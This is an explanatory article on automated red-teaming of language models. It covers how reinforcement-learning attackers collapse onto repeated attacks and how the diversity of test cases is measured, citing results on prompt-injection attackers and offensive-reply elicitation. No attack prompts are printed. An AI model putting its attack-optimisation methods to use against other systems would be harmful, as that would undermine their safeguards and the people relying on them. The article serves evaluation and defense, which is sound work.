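# Exploration methods for generating diverse test cases when red-teaming language models

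## What is automated red-teaming, and why does it need exploration?

Red-teaming a language model means trying to make it fail on purpose, so that its developers find the failures before the public does. At first, people did most of this work by writing questions and reading the answers. Automated red-teaming uses a second language model to write the questions and a classifier to check the answers, and can get through hundreds of thousands of questions. But a model trained to cause failures tends to find one thing that works and repeat it. Since 2022, researchers have tried a range of methods for making it find a wider variety of failures.

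### The loop

The *target* is the language model under test. The *attacker* is the model, or sometimes a search procedure, that generates inputs meant to make the target fail. Each input is a *test case*. The *judge*, a classifier or another language model, labels each target response as a failure or not. The *attack success rate* is the share of test cases that make the target fail.

Suppose an airline wants to know whether its customer-service bot ever invents a refund policy. The attacker writes a question, perhaps whether a bereaved passenger can claim a discount after the flight. The judge compares the bot's answer with the airline's real rules and returns 1 if the bot has made up a rule and 0 if it has not. Then the attacker writes another question. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer C$812.02 after its website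 chatbot described a 90-day window for claiming bereavement fares, even after travel. Another page of the same site ruled such claims out. The customer was not trying to trick the chatbot, so testers have good reason to include ordinary questions as well as hostile ones.

Human testers still bring knowledge that the automated loop lacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes recruiting outsiders for their knowledge of the natural sciences, cybersecurity, regional politics and particular languages. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) says that automation helps cover more of the range of risks, but that the human element is still crucial.

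But human red-teaming is slow and expensive to scale, and people repeat themselves. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, and roughly 80% came from about 50 people. Some workers repeatedly filled in the same template because they earned more by finishing more tasks. The researchers saw no attacks on the models' ability to write code, and their own informal testing found a successful type of attack that was missing from the dataset.

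Automated attackers have since achieved much higher success rates than human testers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports on an automated attacker that specialises in prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that the target reads. The attacker succeeded in 84% of test scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. These success rates don't measure how many different methods the attacker had.

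### What the attacker maximises

An attacker built from a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its *policy*, written $\pi$, is its probability distribution over the texts it may write. If $z$ is the instruction that the attacker receives and $x$ is the test case, then

$$\pi(x \mid z) = \prod_t \pi(x_t \mid z, x_{<t}),$$

so the probability of a whole question is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

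In reinforcement learning the attacker writes test cases, gets a number for each, and training then shifts probability towards the ones with higher numbers. That number is the *reward*. Here it comes from the judge's reading of the target's response $y$, and in the simplest case

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the judge marks } y \text{ as a failure} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With this kind of reward, the average is the attack success rate. Many judges instead return a probability between 0 and 1.

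An attacker that chases reward alone can drift into gibberish that happens to set off the judge. The usual remedy is a *KL penalty* (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), a cost for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally an ordinary pretrained language model:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(x \mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid z)}\right].$$

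It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the attacker favours texts to which the reference model gives little probability. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ R(y) - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of straying.

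One more quantity describes how varied the attacker's output is. *Entropy* measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(x \mid z)\right].$$

A toy version of the airline case shows how these fit together. Suppose the attacker can ask only four questions, about bereavement, illness, missed connections and lost luggage, and the reference model gives each a probability of one in four. The bereavement question makes the bot invent a rule 60% of the time, and each of the others does so 30% of the time. An attacker that asks all four equally often has an entropy of 1.39, no KL penalty and an average reward of 0.375. An attacker that asks about bereavement 97% of the time, and about each other topic 1% of the time, has an entropy of 0.17, a KL divergence of 1.22 and an average reward of 0.59. At $\beta = 0.1$ its penalty is 0.12,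 less than the 0.22 of extra reward, so it scores higher than the even attacker. At $\beta = 0.2$ the penalty doubles and the even attacker scores higher. The objective gives no credit in either case for finding all four weaknesses.

### Repeating what worked, or trying something new

Every reinforcement learning algorithm has to choose between repeating an action that has produced a reward and trying one whose reward is unknown. Trying the unknown action is called *exploration*, and it is unusually hard when searching for prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of twenty tokens. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try.

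Rewards can also be very rare. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), which deals with training attackers against robust frontier models, spells out what this does to a common training method. The attacker writes a group of $K$ test cases for the same task, and training uses the differences among their rewards. If all $K$ fail, or all $K$ succeed, there is no difference to learn from. When each test case succeeds independently with probability $s$, the chance that a group is of any use is

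$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K.$$

With sixteen test cases per group and a success rate of one in a thousand, fewer than 2% of groups provide any training signal. The attacker needs to explore even to get its first success. Once it has one, that success is almost the only thing it can learn from, and training pushes it towards similar test cases.

### The 2022 experiment

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for the field and immediately ran into the repetition problem. Their target was a chatbot made by prompting Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher also served as the attacker, which wrote questions to open a conversation. The judge was a smaller Gopher model they had trained to recognise offensive replies. The team compared four ways of generating the questions.

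In *zero-shot* generation, they gave the attacker a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions to ask someone, and sampled half a million. These drew 18,444 offensive replies. In *few-shot* generation, they added five of those questions to the prompt as examples, favoring ones that had drawn offensive replies. For *supervised learning*, they trained the attacker further on the zero-shot questions that had worked. For *reinforcement learning*, they started from the supervised model and trained it on the judge's score plus a KL penalty. They weighted the penalty by $\alpha$ and the reward term of the training loss by $1-\alpha$, so a lower $\alpha$ weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

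The table below shows two of the ways Perez and colleagues measured variety. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the questions share, so a lower score means more variety. The last column gives the proportion of three-word sequences that are unique. The bottom row is for questions that paid human adversaries wrote for an earlier dataset.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies (%) | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences (%) |
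|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 42.3 | 70.5 |
| Few-shot | 7.7 | 44.3 | 66.8 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7 | 49.8 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7 | 79.3 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3 | 84.4 | 23.3 |
| Human adversaries | 11.7 | 48.5 | 69.1 |

Lowering the penalty weight α to 0.4 looks like a tolerable trade, since success nearly quadruples and variety falls to near the human level. Lowering it by another 0.05 doubles the success rate but almost halves the share of unique sequences. At α = 0.3, the attacker succeeds eleven times as often as zero-shot prompting, but 78% of its questions contain the word "invisible", and most ask the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it. A developer would learn a lot about one weakness from these results, but little about any others.

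Another result in the same paper shows that more success does not always have to mean less variety, at least at moderate success rates. A smaller attacker, with 7 billion parameters and a few-shot prompt weighted heavily towards past successes, drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time. That matches reinforcement learning at α = 0.4, and the questions were almost as varied as the same model's zero-shot questions (a Self-BLEU of 33.7 against 32.5). Some of this success came from provocation, since the judge rated 36% of the questions offensive in themselves.

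The same narrowing has appeared in a newer model than Gopher. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker with a reward for success alone, against a target that was also learning to defend itself. Over three runs of 24 updates each, the attacker's success rate against the original target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while the average distance between its test cases for the same harmful request fell to 61–63% of its starting value. The experiment was small, with 26 requests in the evaluation, and Tava chose the stopping point after looking at interim results. In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell.

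*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found a much milder effect. On average, the successful attacks of its best trained attackers were only slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied. How much variety an attacker loses evidently depends on the set-up, but training for success did not increase variety in either study.

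### Why a tester wants many different failures

Part of the reason is risk estimation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that safety evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If query $i$ produces a failure with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure across $n$ queries is

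$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

A failure that occurs once in a million queries has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of a thousand queries, but will appear about a thousand times in a billion. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adds that small rewordings that keep the meaning can shift these probabilities, so the probability for a single query is a poor guide to the model as a whole. An attacker that keeps asking versions of one question measures a few of the probabilities $p_i$ very precisely and leaves the rest unknown.

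Estimating risk takes more than varied test cases, though. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment, but an attacker's queries come from a different one. The 42% in the table therefore doesn't measure how often the Gopher chatbot would have offended ordinary users. A varied attacker helps find dangerous queries, but someone then has to work out how often people ask them.

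Diversity matters more directly for repair, because developers use successful test cases as training data. *Active Attacks* (2025) argues that a diverse set makes the repaired model more robust to both known and unforeseen attacks. If the airline trains its bot on a thousand rewordings of the bereavement question, the bot will probably get bereavement fares right but may still invent rules about lost luggage.

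OpenAI's recent results with this approach are promising but hard to interpret. OpenAI used its automated attacker to generate training data for GPT-5.6, and the model now fails on only 0.05% of that attacker's direct prompt injections. Because the model trained against the same attacker, this figure mostly measures its resistance to that attacker. OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark is probably a better guide to general robustness. GPT-5.6 had one-sixth as many failures on it as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier.

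A narrow attacker can also make a target look safer than it is. When the airline reruns its attacker on the repaired bot, the success rate may fall from 60% to nearly zero only because the attacker's one question has stopped working. Perez and colleagues say that a run without failures is evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested. Hong and colleagues make the same point in terms of coverage, the share of the existing kinds of failure that a set of test cases has reached. They argue that when coverage is low, the target has not been thoroughly evaluated, however high the attack success rate was. Red-teaming of any kind can be oversold. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) looked at recent cases from the AI industry and surveyed the research literature, and argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security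 theater".

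## How is the diversity of a set of test cases measured?

Different diversity scores measure different things. A thousand rewordings of the bereavement question are about as diverse as a thousand questions on different parts of the airline's rules by some scores, but barely count as more than one question by others. A claim that one attacker is more diverse than another therefore means little unless we know which score was used.

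### What can vary

Two test cases can differ in wording, topic, tactic (how the prompt tries to cause the failure), the target's response, and the underlying fault that makes the target fail. Any of these can vary while the others stay the same. For an airline's chatbot, "Can I still claim the bereavement fare after flying?" and "My aunt died in March, is it too late for the cheaper ticket?" are the same question with almost no words in common. A question about bereavement fares and one about lost luggage differ in topic, but they may expose the same fault if the chatbot makes up a rule whenever its search of the airline's policies finds nothing.

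Developers mostly care about the faults that test cases expose. Identifying a fault requires working out why the target failed, which the prompts alone don't show. The scores below are all proxies for the diversity of these faults, some closer than others.

In practice, an attacker can score well on one kind of variety and poorly on another. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, describe an attacker at OpenAI that did well on the usual diversity metrics. When they read its prompts, they found that it often relied on a small set of tactics, and they then designed a score for tactics alone. Hong and colleagues tested an earlier method that rewarded the attacker for drawing varied responses from the target. The resulting prompts were much more alike than those of an attacker rewarded for new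 prompts. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues for measuring variety in the attacker's goals, because red-teaming is meant to find many kinds of failure.

### Shared wording: Self-BLEU

Self-BLEU builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that compares a text with a set of reference texts. Let $p_k(x)$ be the share of the $k$-word sequences in $x$ that also turn up in the references. Then

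$$\text{BLEU}(x, \text{refs}) = b \left( \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x) \right)^{1/K},$$

where $K$ is the longest sequence considered and $b$ lowers the score of texts that are shorter than their references. Self-BLEU uses all the other test cases as the references and takes the average over the set $X$ of $n$ test cases:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(X) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{BLEU}(x_i, X \setminus \{x_i\}).$$

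A high Self-BLEU score means the test cases repeat each other, so many papers report one minus Self-BLEU. Papers also differ in the length of the word sequences they compare. Hong and colleagues average over sequences of two to five words, while Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, count only single words, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable. A follow-up, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), kept Self-BLEU as its main diversity score for consistency with earlier red-teaming work, which is a fair reason but keeps a weak score in use.

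Self-BLEU is good at catching repeated templates, such as the Gopher attacker's many questions about being invisible, but it misses paraphrases. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. The sentences in the first set describe somewhat different situations, while those in the second mostly rearrange the parts of one sentence about a couple walking their dog. One minus Self-BLEU is 0.486 for the first set and 0.593 for the second, so the metric rates the near-copies as more diverse.

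### Distances between embeddings

An *embedding model*, or encoder, turns a text into a vector and is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The similarity $s_{ij}$ between test cases $i$ and $j$ is usually the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The *embedding distance* is $d_{ij} = 1 - s_{ij}$, which is 0 for identical texts and 1 for vectors at right angles.

The most popular score built on this is the *mean pairwise distance*,

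$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}.$$

*OpenRT* (2026), an open-source red-teaming framework, uses the mean pairwise distance to measure the variety of an attack method's successful prompts. However, the mean can be the same for a few clusters as for an even spread. For example, 100 test cases might form two groups of 50, identical within each group and unrelated (at distance 1) across groups. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,500 cross between the groups, so the mean distance is 2,500/4,950, or about 0.505. A set of 100 test cases that all lie 0.505 apart has the same mean, although it contains 100 different test cases and the first set contains only two.

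Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, show that maximising the mean makes the problem worse. For 16 points in a unit square, the mean distance between pairs is highest, at 0.91, when four points are placed on each corner. Spreading the points across the square gives 0.71. An attacker rewarded only for mean distance could therefore score highly by repeating a few attacks that are far apart.

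*Nearest-neighbour distance*, which some papers call Chamfer distance, looks only at the closest other test case:

$$d_{\text{NN}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j \neq i} d_{ij}.$$

It separates the two sets above, scoring the first 0 and the second 0.505. But it penalizes duplicates so heavily that the score may not reflect any other variation in the set. For example, fifty unrelated test cases, each included twice, also score 0.

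The *Vendi score*, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains. To compute it, put all the similarities $s_{ij}$ into an $n \times n$ matrix $K$, divide by $n$, and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. They add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of a whole, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

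$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

If all $n$ items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If they are all unrelated, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$.

For the two groups of 50, the matrix splits into two blocks. Two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the other 98 are 0, so the entropy is $\log 2$ and the Vendi score is 2. When all 100 test cases lie 0.505 apart, every pair has a similarity of 0.495. One eigenvalue, which reflects what all the test cases have in common, is $(1 + 99 \times 0.495)/100$, or about 0.5. The other 99 are each $0.505/100$ and add up to the remaining half, so the Vendi score is about 19.9.

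| Set of 100 test cases | Mean distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated groups of 50 identical cases | 0.505 | 0 | 2 |
| All cases 0.505 apart | 0.505 | 0.505 | 19.9 |
| Fifty unrelated cases, each written twice | 0.990 | 0 | 50 |

The Vendi score also keeps rising as variety grows. Going from 8 equal, unrelated groups to 16 doubles it, while the mean distance in a large set rises only from about 0.88 to 0.94. But a Vendi score of 20 on real prompts doesn't mean there are 20 kinds of attack, because the scores in the table depend on unrelated texts having a similarity of exactly zero, which real encoders seldom produce.

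Moving an item away from all the others can also lower the score. In Mironov and Prokhorenkova's example with three points on a circle, it falls from 1.941 to 1.916. This happens because the formula treats vectors pointing in opposite directions as closely related. Text embeddings rarely point in opposite directions, so the flaw probably matters little here. Mironov and Prokhorenkova require a diversity measure to rise whenever a distance grows, to be higher for a set with any new item than for one with a duplicate in its place, and to change smoothly. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three requirements. They built two that do, but both take too much computation for practical use.

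### Entropy over labelled categories

The other approach is to sort the test cases into categories and see how evenly they fall. If a share $p_c$ of them belongs to category $c$, the *category entropy* is

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c.$$

Dividing the entropy $H$ by $\log C$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and taking $\exp(H)$ gives an effective number of categories. For the toy attacker that asked about bereavement 97% of the time, the entropy of 0.17 gives 1.18 effective topics out of four. If the test cases within each category are identical and the categories are unrelated, the Vendi score equals $\exp(H)$.

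Whether 1.18 is a fair verdict depends on what the tester wants. The attacker did reach all four topics, and a single question may be enough to reveal a weakness. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with an adjustable order $q$:

$$\text{VS}_q = \left(\sum_i \lambda_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

A low order $q$ gives more weight to rare kinds of test case. If we treat each topic as one repeated question, the toy attacker's score is 1.65 at $q = 0.5$, 1.18 in the limit as $q$ approaches 1 (the ordinary Vendi score) and 1.03 as $q$ goes to infinity. Someone looking for rare failures should use a low order and report which one.

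Categories are the only one of these tools that can measure the diversity of faults directly, but only if someone has diagnosed and labelled the faults. Most labels in practice take less work to produce. Tava, for example, wrote short descriptions of seven families of tactics and gave each successful attack the label of the nearest description in embedding space. A prompt that combined two tactics still got one label, and nobody checked the labels by hand.

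Even so, the labels and the distances did not always change together. Distances shrank in all three of Tava's runs, but category entropy, pooled over all requests and measured on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped clearly in only one. In that run, it was between 0.47 and 0.74 most of the time but between 0.29 and 0.38 at the end. It stayed between 0.47 and 0.65 in the second run and between 0.60 and 0.71 in the third. An attacker can evidently keep a similar mix of tactics while its prompts for each request grow more alike.

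When prompts can carry several labels, diversity can also be measured by how little their labels overlap. *AutoPI* (2026), which tests agents for prompt injection by working through a list of 34 techniques, uses the *Jaccard distance*, which is the fraction of all the labels on two attacks that appear on only one of them. Its successful attacks have an average distance of 0.75, compared with 0.33 for the trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill*. *AutoPI* acknowledges that some of this gap is an artefact, because attacks with fewer labels have less chance to overlap.

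*AutoPI* also has a circularity problem, because it writes attacks from the same list it later uses to count them. To address this, it labels every attacker's successful attacks from the text alone and adds embedding scores that don't use the list.

### Count successes, and the same number of them

Hong and colleagues compute their diversity scores only on test cases whose responses the judge rates above a threshold, and repeat the calculation at several thresholds. This keeps unsuccessful test cases from inflating the score. Suppose an attacker asks the airline's bot 100 questions on many topics, and only the three about bereavement fares make it fail. The full set would look very diverse, even though all the failures are of one kind.

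Tava's distances include failed attacks as well as successful ones, which complicates the comparison with the untrained attacker. Before training, only 20 of the 624 evaluation attacks (about 3%) succeeded. By the end, most first attempts did. The distances therefore cover mostly failed attacks before training and mostly successful ones after it. There were too few early successes to offer a good alternative, but the drop in distance could overstate how much useful variety the attacker lost.

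Deng and colleagues try to isolate what made a successful prompt work. For each successful prompt, they take its embedding and subtract the embedding of the most similar prompt that failed. They then measure the distances between the resulting vectors. This measure and one minus Self-BLEU can move in opposite directions. When the attacker wrote as a particular made-up expert, one minus Self-BLEU fell from 0.61 to 0.51, while the new distance rose slightly, from 0.92 to 0.96.

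Keeping only successes also makes diversity scores hard to compare, because attackers then have sets of different sizes and most scores depend on size. A Vendi score can't exceed the number of items. Self-BLEU rises as the set grows, since each text has more references to match. Nearest-neighbour distance tends to fall, because a bigger set is more likely to contain something close. Mean pairwise distance is an exception, because a random subset has the same expected value as the whole set, though a small subset gives a noisy estimate.

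The simplest remedy is to draw the same number of successes from each attacker, many times, and average the scores. *AutoPI* shows how much this can change a comparison. When all successes are counted, its broadest version covers 31 of the 34 techniques, while PIMiner, a rival that builds a library of attack strategies beforehand, covers 22. With 98 successes each, the scores are 22.9 and 20.4. With eight each, PIMiner leads, because each of its attacks combines about five techniques while *AutoPI* uses fewer than two. *AutoPI* leads from about 60 successes onwards. Equal sample sizes are therefore necessary, but a curve over several sizes is safer than a single size, which can mislead because the ranking may depend on the size chosen.

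### Length, encoder and gibberish

Longer prompts tend to lie closer together. Among the untrained attacker's prompts in Tava's study, the average distance was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. Training made the prompts longer, roughly doubling their length in two of the three runs. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the share of the original distance that remained after training rose from 0.61–0.63 to 0.68–0.72. This comparison removes about a fifth of the apparent loss, but some effect of length probably remains because the longest band had no upper limit.

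The choice of encoder can change the result. On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, PIMiner's successes are about as spread out as *AutoPI*'s when measured with one encoder and more spread out when measured with another. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested mean pairwise distance with three encoders designed to capture meaning. With one, it was poor at detecting both how many topics a set contained and how evenly they were spread. With another it did reasonably well on both, and with the third it did well only on evenness. A fourth encoder, built to capture writing style, was no use for measuring variety of meaning. For red-teaming, this suggests reporting results from at least two encoders. Removing content that shouldn't count towards diversity also helps. *AutoPI* masks the attacker's goal before embedding a prompt, so that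 the distances mainly reflect how the attack works.

Gibberish can score high on diversity metrics. When Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the words within ordinary sentences, one minus Self-BLEU, computed on four-word sequences, rose from 88% to 99%. Using embeddings only partly avoids this problem. Shuffling barely changed the mean pairwise distance between embeddings, but grammatical sentences that made no sense raised it from 0.27 to 0.42. Counting only successful test cases removes some gibberish from a red-teaming set, but not the gibberish that the judge happens to flag as a success. A tester still needs to read a sample, or at least filter out text to which a language model assigns very low probability.

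### Do the scores match human judgement?

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested diversity metrics on responses written by crowdworkers. They asked each worker to write five responses to a prompt, as different as possible, then to pick one and rephrase it five times without changing its meaning. A good metric should give the first set a higher diversity score than the second.

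The researchers used the best possible cut-off for each score on three writing tasks. The share of distinct word sequences, a measure closely related to Self-BLEU, sorted 67% to 77% of the sets correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best embedding score sorted 79% to 90% correctly, and ratings from other crowdworkers sorted 81% to 95% correctly.

Tevet and Berant also varied a language model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. The word-sequence score tracked temperature better than human ratings did. They concluded that temperature mostly changes the wording of a model's output and has less effect on the content. An attacker could therefore improve its Self-BLEU by raising the temperature, even if the content of its test cases became no more varied.

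Human ratings are also imperfect. In Tevet and Berant's pilot studies, people rated varied sets lower when the writing was bad, and struggled to judge sets of more than ten texts. To avoid the cost of human ratings, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the sets, then checked 70 comparisons with five trained annotators. GPT-4o agreed with each annotator 80.6% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

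Self-BLEU on three-word sequences agreed with those ratings about which set was more diverse 48% to 53% of the time on the main dataset, which is no better than chance. Nearest-neighbour distance, mean distance and the Vendi score, all computed on embeddings, agreed 72% to 81% of the time. Corrupted text pulled Self-BLEU's average down. Its agreement there was only 28% to 40%, and GPT-4o had been told not to count nonsense as diversity. On well-written sentences Self-BLEU agreed with the ratings 67% to 74% of the time, and on one of two further datasets it matched the embedding scores.

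Instead of using ratings, Su and colleagues built sets whose diversity they knew. They drew 10,000 sentences at a time from Wikipedia and varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how far apart the topics were. Then they checked whether each of 21 embedding-based scores ranked the sets correctly. Graph Entropy, which first links the texts into a network, did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect ordering). Nearest-neighbour distance got 0.82 and the Vendi score 0.77. Mean pairwise distance did so much worse that their first recommendation is not to use it.

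That seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who found mean distance almost as good as the Vendi score. Set size is a likely explanation. Zhang's sets had four sentences each, which leaves little room for the clusters that make mean distance misleading, and red-teaming sets are usually much larger.

None of the three studies used attack prompts, which could matter most for nearest-neighbour distance. The Wikipedia sets had at most five sentences from any one article, so they probably contained few near-duplicates, but trained attackers produce many. In Tava's runs, the share of pairs with a similarity above 0.95 rose from under 5% to between 13% and 21%. With that much repetition, nearest-neighbour distance may reflect the near-duplicates more than the range of attacks, so it makes sense to remove them first and report their share separately.

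## Why does a trained attacker keep repeating itself?

Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for each success, with nothing extra for a new kind of success. This reward alone favors neither variety nor repetition. The attacker comes to repeat itself because some attacks work slightly better than others or are slightly more common at the start, and training amplifies these small advantages.

### No credit for a second way to succeed

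Let $R(x)$ be the probability that test case $x$ makes the target fail. Without a KL penalty, training maximises the expected reward,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,R(x).$$

Suppose questions about bereavement fares and questions about lost luggage each make the airline's bot invent a rule 60% of the time. An attacker then scores 0.6 whether it asks only about bereavement fares, only about lost luggage, or any mixture of the two. If the luggage questions work only 59% of the time, the attacker gets the highest score by never asking about luggage.

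Dymetman (2026) makes the general point in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that when each output either always succeeds or always fails, every distribution over the successful outputs gets a perfect score, including one that produces the same output every time. D'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* that the thousandth copy of a familiar answer earns as much as an answer the model has never given before. Both papers are about training models on problems with checkable answers, but an attacker whose judge returns 1 or 0 gets the same kind of reward.

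### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL penalty does distinguish between these policies, because some of them stay closer to the reference model. To see how much variety it protects, we can work out which policy scores highest. Fix the instruction $z$ and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x) R(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}, \qquad \sum_x \pi(x) = 1.$$

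*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. Add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, differentiate with respect to $\pi(x)$, and set the result to zero:

$$R(x) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Rearranging gives $\log \pi(x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x) + R(x)/\beta + c$, where $c$ is the same for every test case. Taking exponentials, and choosing $c$ so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

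$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(x')\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x')}{\beta}\right).$$

Dymetman confirms that this is the only maximum by rewriting the objective as $J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

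Dividing the formula for one test case by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) draw two conclusions from this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. First, a small difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. Second, two attacks with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If the reference model writes a hundred bereavement questions for every luggage question, and both kinds work equally well, the best policy keeps that ratio whatever the penalty weight.

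### Three families of attack

Suppose an attacker can choose among three families of attack, which the reference model uses equally often. The families succeed 60%, 50% and 50% of the time. The table applies the formula, treating each family as a single test case. The effective number of families is the exponential of the category entropy.

| Penalty weight β | Share of best family | Share of each other family | Effective number of families | Average success rate |
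|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 3.00 | 53.3% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 27% | 2.91 | 54.5% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 21% | 2.65 | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 79% | 11% | 1.95 | 57.9% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0.7% | 1.08 | 59.9% |

At β = 0.02 the attacker has almost stopped using two families that work half the time, and its success rate is only 6.6 percentage points above the reference model's. A developer would probably rather keep those two families than gain the 6.6 points.

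A tester could choose a higher β, but the right value depends on gaps in success between strategies, which nobody knows in advance. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that no fixed β is safe for every gap. As the gap between the best strategy and the second best grows relative to β, the optimal policy's probability of using the best one approaches 1. With three equally common families, the best one gets at least 99% of the probability when its lead is about 5.3 times β. Raising β also keeps the attacker's success rate closer to the reference model's, which may be very low against a robust target.

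The formula doesn't always predict collapse. If several attacks always succeed and everything else always fails, then as β approaches zero the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to the attacks that work, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. The filtered model's attacks are as varied as the successful attacks the reference model generates.

He argues that real training tends not to reach the filtered model, because a neural network usually can't represent it exactly. In his toy example, three of five possible outputs succeed, and the filtered model gives those three probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate policy keeps their proportions and succeeds 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and succeeds 98% of the time. With his numbers, the second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064, so a network that can reach only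 these two policies would then do better by collapsing onto one output.

### Small leads grow during training

The formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. The route matters too, because an attacker learns only from the test cases it happens to write. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study this with a simple model in which the policy chooses directly among a list of outcomes. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, and its *advantage* $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, then under expected reward alone

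$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Each advantage is multiplied by how often the outcome already occurs. Suppose 30% of an attacker's questions are about bereavement and 20% are about luggage, and both kinds always work, while the other 50% never do. The average reward is 0.5, so both kinds have an advantage of 0.5. But the products are 0.15 for bereavement and 0.10 for luggage, so the attacker comes to favor bereavement questions even more, although both kinds work equally well.

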